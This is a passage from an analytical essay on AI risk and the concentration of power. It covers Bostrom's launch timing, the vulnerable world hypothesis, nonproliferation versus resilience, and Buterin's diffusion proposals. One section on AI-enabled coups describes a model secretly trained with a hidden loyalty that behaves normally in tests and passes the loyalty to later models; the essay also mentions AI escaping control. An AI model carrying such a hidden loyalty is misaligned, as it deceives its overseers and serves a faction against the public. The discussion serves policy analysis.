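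Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to delay it can backfire. Like Drexler, he worries that rivals might continue development during a pause and that enforcement might be oppressive. He adds that a pause might move development into secret military projects or become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, if competition allows one.

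### Consent, fairness and future people

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses to have heart surgery. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

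Häggström also thinks Bostrom measures the wrong thing, because people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, for instance because they have different beliefs about how risky AGI is. Häggström calls it paternalism to override their preferences on those grounds, and at high levels of risk he is surely right. Nobody should be able to impose a 50% chance of death on unwilling people by promising the survivors a long life.

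Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That argument covers only people who are already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after them, and there is no opposing wish to offset this one.

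In reply to such criticism, Bostrom has said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. He has also argued that voters and governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than about all possible future people. That seems true, but even a small concern for the future would change his results. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

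Fairness between living people also affects when to launch. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives them priority should launch sooner. Jones's model gives the same result for the poor. At γ = 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and so would accept the AI with a 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse. But this assumes that the poor will share in the benefits. Bostrom's calculation uses average life expectancy, and he notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that killed 97% of humanity and gave the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would pass his simplest test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

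The same problem arises when everyone survives but a few people rule. In all of the models discussed here, a long and comfortable life under a permanent dictatorship counts as much as an equally long and comfortable life in a free country. Jones gives everyone the same consumption. Growiec and Prettner model an AI takeover, but they leave out inequality and which people hold power. Clancy weighs income and health against deaths. Bostrom sets aside who gains most from superintelligence, and mentions concentration of power only as a possible side effect of a badly designed pause.

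Bostrom's simplest model also requires life after the launch to have a positive value, so it can't represent a fate worse than death. Suppose 1,400 years of oppression were as bad as 1,400 good years are good. Launching would then be worse than never launching if the chance of such oppression were above about 49%, even with no risk of extinction.

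## Does holding back dangerous technology require concentrated power?

People might accept some risk of oppression if only a very powerful government could prevent something worse. Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument that they may one day face this choice. He finds that most ways to protect civilization from a sufficiently dangerous invention would work only against some kinds of danger. Extremely effective policing and strong global governance together would work against most kinds, but both concentrate power.

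### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic default condition by three features of today's world. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives. Most care about things like money, status and comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it themselves.

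Societies can survive without preventing every crime as long as individuals can't do too much damage. No state prevents every murder, for example, but one murderer rarely kills many people. A future technology could remove this limit, or give ordinary governments and companies a reason to do enormous harm. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, or the death of at least 15% of the world's population. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that percentage of humanity.

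### Four kinds of vulnerability

The simplest danger is a weapon that almost anyone can make, such as Bostrom's imaginary atomic bomb of glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people today, and each might destroy a city. A weapon that is harder to make can also be dangerous if a single use does enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be a global catastrophe.

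Governments with ordinary motives could also cause a disaster. During the Cold War, each superpower had nuclear missiles on submarines that could survive a first strike, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" scenario in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacked first would survive, so each would have a reason to attack before the other did.

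Sometimes no single person or state can do much harm, but many can profit from each doing a little harm. Bostrom's example is a world where greenhouse gases warm the climate by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Each driver and factory owner would still gain from burning fuel, even though their combined emissions would ruin civilization.

Finally, careful people may use a technology without knowing that it is dangerous. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake came in the later calculation. But wartime leaders might have accepted a small known risk of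 such a fire, so his purer example of unknown danger is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet, which he thinks is extremely unlikely.

### Why most remedies are not general enough

Bostrom considers four responses: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals much more effectively, or govern states much more effectively. He thinks completely halting technological development is unrealistic and steering it is only a partial remedy.

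Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from a weapon that is easy to make, because a few remaining attackers are enough to cause devastation. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would cut this risk by only 5 or 10%. As a rough calculation, suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation is between one and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the old number was enough and the new one isn't. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so the risk falls by about 0.3/4, or 7.5 percentage points.

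Better motives would do more to prevent a first strike than to prevent harm to which many people each contribute a little, because only a few governments would have to change. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries that trust each other as Finland and Sweden do. When many people each do a little harm, Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1% of income would tempt half the world's population. If people became twice as resistant, they might refuse a gain of 1.5% but would still accept one of 3%.

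Narrower measures have gaps as well. Governments can restrict access to uranium but not to common materials like glass and metal. Punishment doesn't deter people who expect to die. Secrecy is hard to keep, because a scientist who wants colleagues to stop publishing has to tell them why, which spreads the dangerous idea. Even if nobody talks, somebody else may discover the idea independently.

| Vulnerability | Better motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
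|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction | Little help | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police |
| Safe first strike | Some help | Could make it worse | Essential |
| Many small harms | Little help | Needed if the harm is hard to trace | Needed to make every state take part |
| Hidden danger | No help | Little help | Helps only once somebody suspects the danger |

The last row is an exception to Bostrom's general solution. By his definition, people who cooperated perfectly would still use a technology with a hidden danger because they would expect the benefits to exceed the harms, and a world government could make the same mistake.

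### The freedom tag

To show what very effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a name he says is intentionally Orwellian. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world income.

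Voters would probably reject such a system today, but attacks could change their minds. Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear bombs had already destroyed several cities, many people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. By then it might be too late to start building the system, because that would take years, while a blogger might explain within days how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

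Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular beliefs. If people with a harmful ideology captured a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that an AI police force could remove the fear of revolt, which helps keep rulers from killing their own people.

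His main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and officials would see only the information they needed. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", in the hope of keeping most of the benefits of a liberal society. Both are ideas for research rather than working designs.

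Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely, by taking the place of a cruder one begun in a panic. But a frightened government could take over the careful project and remove its safeguards. He leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the dangers.

### Many holders or one controller

The following numbers are invented. Suppose *N* people or organisations hold a dangerous technology, and each has an independent chance *p* of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

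1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the yearly risk is:

| Holders | No defence | Defence that stops 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | about 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | about 10% |

Nearly all the holders are harmless, but with a million of them, a catastrophe within a year is almost certain. Halving *p* would still leave the risk above 99%.

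Suppose a single controller keeps the technology from everyone else and has a yearly chance *q* of abusing its power just as catastrophically. Without the defence, the controller is safer than a million holders even if *q* is very high, but with the defence it is safer only if *q* is below about 10%.

Limiting the technology to a thousand holders keeps the risk from them at 1% a year, even without a defence, but somebody has to enforce the limit, and the enforcer may abuse its power too. If *q* is 5%, the total risk is about 6% a year, most of it from the enforcer. If *q* is above about 8.6%, people would be safer with a million holders and the defence.

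None of these options is safe for long. A yearly risk of 10% becomes about 65% over a decade, and a yearly risk of 1% becomes 63% over a century. Combining the limit with the defence cuts the risk of misuse to 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, but the risk from the enforcer remains. Defences are therefore valuable even to someone who favours strict control, and they make it possible to relax that control.

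Nobody knows *p* or *q* for any real technology, and the disasters they refer to can differ greatly. For example, people might overthrow a tyrant after ten years, or a tyrant with perfect surveillance might rule forever. The holders are not really independent either. Bostrom expects the first attack to give other people the idea, which would raise *p* for everyone at once.

### Is the world really becoming more vulnerable?

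The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 response to Bostrom's draft, he writes that he has never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

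Kelly's claim is probably too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot killed 149 other people by deliberately crashing an airliner. It would have been difficult for one person to kill that many so quickly in 1815, though perhaps possible with fire. But Hanson is right that fears about lone attackers have gone well beyond what the evidence supports.

The absence of a trend still can't rule out a sudden jump. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so they would have no data pointing to the danger. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could light a magnesium fire that spread across the planet.

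The rival view, which Nielsen calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", is that civilization is extremely unlikely to discover a technology that makes its destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing and governance. Nielsen used to accept this implicitly but now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously. He thinks many other disputes about risk stem from this disagreement, since people who believe in a friendly world have little reason to accept extraordinary controls.

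Hanson's further objection doesn't depend on past trends. He worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". People can always imagine extreme disasters that more government would prevent, and others that it would cause. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new disadvantages of global governance as well as new advantages. Bostrom answers that the disadvantages are already well known. That is fair for censorship and police abuse, but less so for a world government with AI surveillance, which nobody has ever lived under.

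### Could a global government increase the danger?

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok, who argued that faster progress can supply antidotes in time, tries to fill this gap. He points out that states have come closer than anyone else to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A global government might prevent wars of conquest, but it could still turn on its own people. A Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, but a world government would have no neighbours to remove it.

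Tabarrok expects even a well-meaning world government to become dangerous. To prevent every catastrophe, it would have to stay in power, so it would treat opponents as a threat to humanity. It would suppress even harmless inventions if they might create rival centres of wealth, which could threaten its power as merchants and industrialists once threatened that of landed nobles. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's proposals include AI surveillance of everyone and, possibly, a nuclear arsenal under global control.

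A world government's mistakes would also be hard to correct. When one country bans a useful line of research, scientists elsewhere can continue it and show that the ban was wrong, but if a world government bans it, nobody is left to develop the antidote it might have produced. Tabarrok adds that having the power to solve a problem doesn't make a government solve it. Many states could tax pollution within their own borders, for example, but subsidise fossil fuels instead.

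These are good reasons to think that *q* could be large, but they don't show that it must be larger than the danger of misuse. Bostrom also wants a narrower power than Tabarrok's examples suggest. A government would need to suppress only acts that almost everyone strongly opposes, not control the rest of the economy, but it would be difficult to keep the government to that task once it could monitor everything.

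A reader of Tabarrok's essay objects that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary only if a particular kind of invention appeared, such as a pathogen that let one person kill billions. The reader is right about the passage, but this condition matters less in practice because Bostrom also thinks it may be too late to build the surveillance system once the invention appears.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. In his essay "Balance of Power", which Binance quotes, he writes that a government's power to ruin someone "far exceeds anything a corporation could do". Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports his worry that governments stop acting as neutral rule-makers and start competing to get what they want. His answer to the vulnerable world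 hypothesis is d/acc, a programme to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power.

Tabarrok accepts that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good, and Bostrom recommends starting with such measures. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. A few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own machines. This arrangement would concentrate control over one input without giving anyone control over everything. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, since only nine states have them more than eighty years after Hiroshima, even though there is no world government to stop them from spreading. But uranium is much easier to control than an idea or a file.

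### Resilience or nonproliferation

AI is much closer to a file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), argues against nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations have powerful AI. Governments can try this by restricting exports of chips, licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover when something goes wrong.

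Critics of nonproliferation think it would fail because the methods for building capable AI are already widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. Criminals can ignore licences, and a government would have to watch more and more people to keep its controls effective. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues likewise warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

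Nonproliferation can also leave people badly exposed if it fails. If the main defence against an attack is keeping a certain model from attackers, a single leak can remove that defence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on the same few models, one flaw affects all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restricting access also means that fewer outside researchers can study the models closely.

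A resilient society would place its defences closer to where harm could occur. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders, and laboratories could restrict access to dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker used AI. Hospitals and schools could get help finding and fixing flaws in their software. Early warning systems would also help with natural disasters. These measures spread responsibility across many institutions instead of giving one agency control over who may build which technologies.

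In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. They expect that a government seeking a longer delay would first restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps research itself. They compare this to the US government's attempts to control encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It eventually gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

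Encryption mostly helps defenders, though, so little harm followed when the controls failed. Failure could do much more harm with a tool that mostly helps attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This difficulty is a serious weakness in their proposal, because resilience protects nobody until those agencies build it.

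Their preferred policy could also backfire if AI becomes able to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models and competition might make a superintelligence harder to contain, and that policies against one kind of future can worsen the other. They recommend promoting openness cautiously and changing course if necessary, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

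### Buying time

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes the most advanced AI at any moment from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so few organisations can build them. But once somebody has built a model with a given ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly. A task that needed a huge computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

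Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner therefore wants to use the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Developers can test their newest models to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, and society can prepare by stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and securing power grids. She supports limited delays, such as keeping the newest models private for months or years, because they lengthen the buffer.

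Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, ten organisations hold the technology at first and the number grows tenfold every year. The yearly risk reaches 1% after two years, about 10% after three and 63% after four. A defence that stops 99% of attempts, ready by the third year, would cut that year's risk from 10% to 0.1%. By the fifth year, however, a million organisations would hold the technology and the risk would be back to 10%. So the defence has to keep improving, and a delay helps mainly if people use it to do that. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes control.

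### If attack stays easier than defence

In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix Choussat argues that some monopoly on power is unavoidable if advanced AI makes it cheap to design weapons that nobody can defend against, which he expects. Defenders have to prepare for every threat, while an attacker can choose the least protected target or release two pandemics at once. If even one cheap weapon with no defence could destroy civilization, spreading AI widely would put that weapon in somebody's hands. Choussat concludes that a central authority must get the most powerful AI first and stop others from building it. He expects the United States and China to do this together.

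The conclusion follows only if such a weapon exists and becomes cheap before anyone finds another way to stop it. Mirror bacteria may be a weapon without an adequate defence, but scientists have so far chosen not to make them, without a central authority compelling them. That restraint may not last once the work becomes easy, and it would not stop someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

Choussat also thinks life under a monopoly might be tolerable. If AI made the world extremely rich, a few generous rulers could give everyone a comfortable life at almost no cost to themselves. A commenter replies that many people enjoy having power over others, and that comfort won't last for people who can't defend it. They argue that ordinary people gained political rights partly because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and conclude that cheap offensive weapons can be good.

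A gun gives its owner some power to resist a ruler without endangering the whole country. A pathogen that kills billions would also kill the owner's neighbours, and a single owner who didn't care about that could release it.

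## Why might fast progress require limits on who holds power?

Power can also become concentrated without any ban or surveillance, if the leading company or country gets so far ahead that nobody can check it. In his essay "Balance of Power", published in December 2025, Buterin argues that fast progress now tends to produce this result. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of the world's progress comes from very large actors, such as big companies and governments.
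2. Size brings economies of scale. An actor with twice the resources can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead widens.
3. In the past, large organisations were expensive and clumsy to run, and their knowledge leaked to smaller rivals. Both of these things limited the lead.
4. Automation now makes large organisations easier to run, and companies can sell products that customers can use but not inspect, so less knowledge leaks.
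5. A society that wants fast progress without extreme concentration of power therefore has to spread technology, and control over it, on purpose.

The fourth step matters most because leaders have long had an advantage, and only the weakening of the brakes on it is new. Henry Ford's rivals could buy one of his cars and take it apart. But someone who uses an AI model through a company's website sees only its answers, while the trained parameters stay on the company's computers. A huge number of people can therefore use the technology without gaining any control over it.

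The old limits on a leader's advantage still work to some extent. Ideas spread faster online than they did through letters and trade fairs, and engineers still take what they know to their next job. Large companies also still fail. Nokia sold almost 40% of the world's mobile phones in 2008 and had left the business by 2014. Buterin identifies the forces that matter, but nobody has measured whether these limits have become too weak to hold a leader back.

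### How far ahead can a leader get?

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a leader's size lets it grow by *h* more per year than a follower would on its own. The follower also copies what it can, which closes a share *d* of the gap each year. If *R* is the leader's output divided by the follower's, then

growth rate of *R* = *h* − *d* × (*R* − 1)

Copying helps the follower more as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's stops changing when copying cancels out the leader's advantage, at *R* = 1 + *h*/*d*. If *h* and *d* are both 5%, the leader ends up twice as large as the follower, but if *d* falls to 1%, it ends up six times as large.

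People might not notice for a long time that copying has become harder. If the leader and the follower start out equal, the leader is about 1.5 times as large as the follower after ten years when *d* is 5%, and 1.6 times as large when *d* is 1%. After fifty years, the leader is 2.0 times as large when *d* is 5%, and 4.8 times as large when *d* is 1%.

The lead has a limit here because the leader's advantage stays the same. It may have no limit if being ahead makes the leader grow faster still, for instance because profits from one product pay for research on the next. Suppose the growth advantage is *k* × (*R* − 1) instead of *h*. The growth rate of *R* is then (*k* − *d*) × (*R* − 1), so the follower catches up if *d* is larger than *k*, and the lead grows without bound if *k* is larger than *d*. For a leader that starts out 1.5 times as large:

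| Years | *k* = 3%, *d* = 5% | *k* = 5%, *d* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 10.6 |

In the right-hand column, the ratio becomes infinite after about 55 years. No real leader could get that far ahead, because it would run out of customers, energy or land first. But a fairly small change in how easily followers copy the leader can determine whether the gap closes or widens.

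Faster progress leaves the gap unchanged if *h* and *d* both double, but widens it if invention speeds up while copying still takes a fixed number of years. Buterin's argument is most convincing in the second case. A follower who always stays five years behind has 86% of the leader's output if both grow by 3% a year, but only 27% if both grow by 30%, the rate that Growiec and Prettner assumed for an economy with advanced AI.

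### Labour that doesn't have to consent

Someone can be much richer than everyone else without being able to rule them, because rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove a check on leaders, which is that they need other people to carry out their orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could replace people who might refuse an illegal order with machines that would carry it out. The leader of an AI company might do something similar without holding public office.

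Another worry is that someone at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to serve them secretly while it behaves normally in tests. Developers increasingly use AI models to build new ones, so the loyalty might pass from one generation to the next. Eventually several government agencies and armed forces might depend on systems that share it. A human conspiracy of that size would need thousands of people to keep quiet.

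Exclusive access to the most capable AI system is another route to power. For a while, a handful of people might be the only ones able to use it, and they could have it plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons. Their lead is also most likely to compound in this case, because an AI that does AI research speeds up the work of whoever owns it, which could push *k* above *d*.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme concentration of power. The first project to build superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, and disarm every other military without bloodshed. It alone would then decide whether to give power back to others. Forethought calls this scenario speculative.

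The cost of copying a new AI ability still falls quickly, as Toner pointed out, but a short delay matters more as progress speeds up. If the amount of useful work that AI systems can do doubles every year, a follower six months behind can do 71% as much as the leader. If that amount grows a hundredfold every year, the same follower can do 10% as much.

A company would also need weapons, or control over people who have them, before it could use this advantage to rule. Governments already have both, so people in office who acquire AI may be a more immediate danger than AI companies.

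Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, audits that check the systems for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies. For example, a legislature could monitor the executive with the same capable AI that the executive uses. These measures limit the people at the top without giving a dangerous model to everyone. However, no existing method can guarantee that auditors would find deliberately hidden loyalties.

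### Do limits on power slow growth?

If limiting power meant giving up most of the progress, few people would accept the limits. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in 2009 that a one-party state led by reasonably enlightened people can simply impose difficult but important policies. China's growth at the time seemed to prove him right.

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues tested the broader idea in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 that include 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries tend to become democratic just after their economies have shrunk, so in a simple comparison the slump or the recovery could look like an effect of democracy. They therefore adjusted for each country's recent economic history. They found that a country that becomes democratic is about 20% richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been,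 or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Something else might have caused both democracy and growth, so they also used the fact that a country is more likely to become democratic when others in its region with a similar political history do. Counting only the changes that these regional waves explain, they found a gain of about 25%.

The study can't show which part of democracy helps, because free elections, limits on the executive and wider political participation usually arrive together. The result also doesn't mean that elections make every country rich. Acemoglu and colleagues write that a democratic North Korea would become more like the average electoral democracy in their data, a group that includes Bangladesh and Nepal, and would not turn into South Korea.

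*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) divides autocracies into personalist ones, where one person or a small elite holds power, and institutionalised ones, where a party, an army or a legislature restrains the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, average economic growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise have been.

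One study that controlled for other differences between countries found that any growth disadvantage of autocracy was concentrated in personalist regimes, where power rests with a single leader. China's fastest growth came after Mao, when the Communist Party placed some limits on its leaders. Singapore also has a strong ruling party, and Britain had a parliament when it industrialised, though few people could vote. So the famous cases of growth under authoritarian rule are better evidence that growth doesn't require elections than that it doesn't require limits on rulers.

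This may be a little too simple. The penalty for personal rule was statistically significant in only three of the seven main comparisons, and the six measures of personal rule often conflict, even on whether Mao was a personalist dictator.

Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, using data from over 180 states and territories going back to 1789. Concentrated power is therefore a gamble, which produced prosperity in Singapore and ruin in Mobutu's Zaire. The world can survive bad results in some countries and learn from them, but if one power dominated, everyone would depend on how that power turned out.

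Limits on rulers probably haven't slowed countries' growth much, and they may well have increased it. This evidence is weaker support for limits on companies, because a research laboratory may need to be big to make progress, whereas a country doesn't seem to need an unchecked ruler to grow. Advanced AI could also weaken the link between democracy and growth. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracies grow partly by providing better schooling and health care, which make people more productive. If machines did most of the work, a government would have less economic reason to look after its people.

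### Who gets the benefits?

Growth can also leave most people behind. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue that people share the gains from technology only when they have enough power to demand it. Watermills and windmills made medieval farming more productive, but peasants had to work the land of the powerful, who spent much of the extra wealth on cathedrals. The cotton gin greatly increased the productivity of the American South without bringing prosperity to the enslaved people who picked the cotton.

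Acemoglu and Johnson's most detailed case is early industrial Britain. Cotton textiles became one of the country's largest industries, yet *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) reports that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. The economist David Ricardo had expected machinery to help workers but later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

The gains spread much more widely in the early and middle twentieth century. Ford's electric assembly lines replaced some manual work but also created new jobs in his factories and at businesses that supplied parts or served drivers. Employers needed so many workers that trade unions grew strong enough to bargain with them. More people could vote, and governments broke up monopolies and taxed profits to pay for schools and health care. Acemoglu and Johnson think all of this weakened in the United States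 after 1980, when the wages of less educated workers fell behind and some workers earned less in 2000 than they had twenty years earlier.

These cases fit the argument well, but Acemoglu and Johnson chose them, and some have other explanations. Britain fought long wars with France during early industrialisation, and its population grew quickly. Both would have held wages down anyway. Wages were clearly rising by the middle of the nineteenth century, before most British workers could vote. High demand for labour can apparently raise wages even when workers have little political power.

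AI is a particular concern because it might reduce both the demand for labour and workers' bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson say automation can raise wages if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough hiring in related industries. They want developers to build tools that help people do more, including people with little education, instead of machines that replace them. Like differential technological development, this is a way of steering technology, but it sorts inventions by who gains from them rather than by how dangerous they are.

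### Making technology spread

Buterin's answer is to force more diffusion, as some rules already do. The European Union requires phones to have a standard charging port, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to lock customers into its own accessories. Bans on non-compete clauses let employees take their skills to a rival. "Copyleft" software licences let anyone change a program, provided they share the source code of any version they distribute.

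He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on a company that shares its technology. Another proposal is "adversarial interoperability", a term from the writer Cory Doctorow for connecting a new product to an existing one without its maker's permission. For example, a small company could offer a different app for reading posts on a large social network. In the model above, sharing technology raises *d*. Interoperability can also lower *k*, because people no longer have to join the largest network to reach its users.

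A company may invest less if it has to share what it invents. If a sharing rule lowered everyone's growth from 3% to 2.5% a year, the leader's output after 25 years would be about 11% lower than without the rule. But if a follower had half the leader's output with the rule and a sixth without it, the follower would still produce more than two and a half times as much with the rule. If growth stayed lower forever, it would take about 225 years for the follower to lose this advantage. So the rule could leave followers better off for a very long time, unless it slowed growth much more than this.

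Forced sharing doesn't always destroy a large company's ability to do research. In 1956 the United States settled an antitrust case by making AT&T license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to almost any American company for free. AT&T remained enormous, and its laboratories later created the Unix operating system. But its protected telephone monopoly paid for the research, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a company with strong competitors.

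The bigger problem is that some technologies shouldn't spread. Requiring a common charging port is harmless, but requiring a company to publish a model that can design pathogens would enable many more people to cause a catastrophe. Regulators would have to exempt such models, which would give companies a strong reason to describe everything profitable as dangerous. Regulators could instead require companies to give rivals and outside researchers supervised access, but the companies would then keep control of their models, which is the situation Buterin wants to change. He hopes that better defences will make it safe for many people to hold powerful technology.

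Enforcement also takes power. A regulator that can make the world's largest companies hand over their technology has to be stronger than they are, and it could use that power to punish its critics or help its friends. A tax on proprietary products would give officials a lot of discretion, because they would have to decide how proprietary each product is.

Some of these remedies need much less power than others. To get rid of non-compete clauses, courts only have to stop enforcing them. To allow adversarial interoperability, a government mostly has to stop punishing people who take products apart and build on them. These changes remove a protection that the state now gives to large companies, so they don't require a powerful new agency. But they also achieve less. For example, a law that lets people study a product is of little use if the important part never leaves the company's data centre.

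### Sharing ownership instead

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules. To spread ownership, people and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the proposal "basically the status quo" and says that he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

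Shared ownership avoids two of the problems with forced diffusion. The company keeps its scale, and a shareholder in Brazil gets dividends and votes without getting a copy of the model. It is less clear whether those votes would give anyone real control.

Bostrom compares his proposal with a project run by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Even if all Americans had an equal stake in the government project, its global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92.

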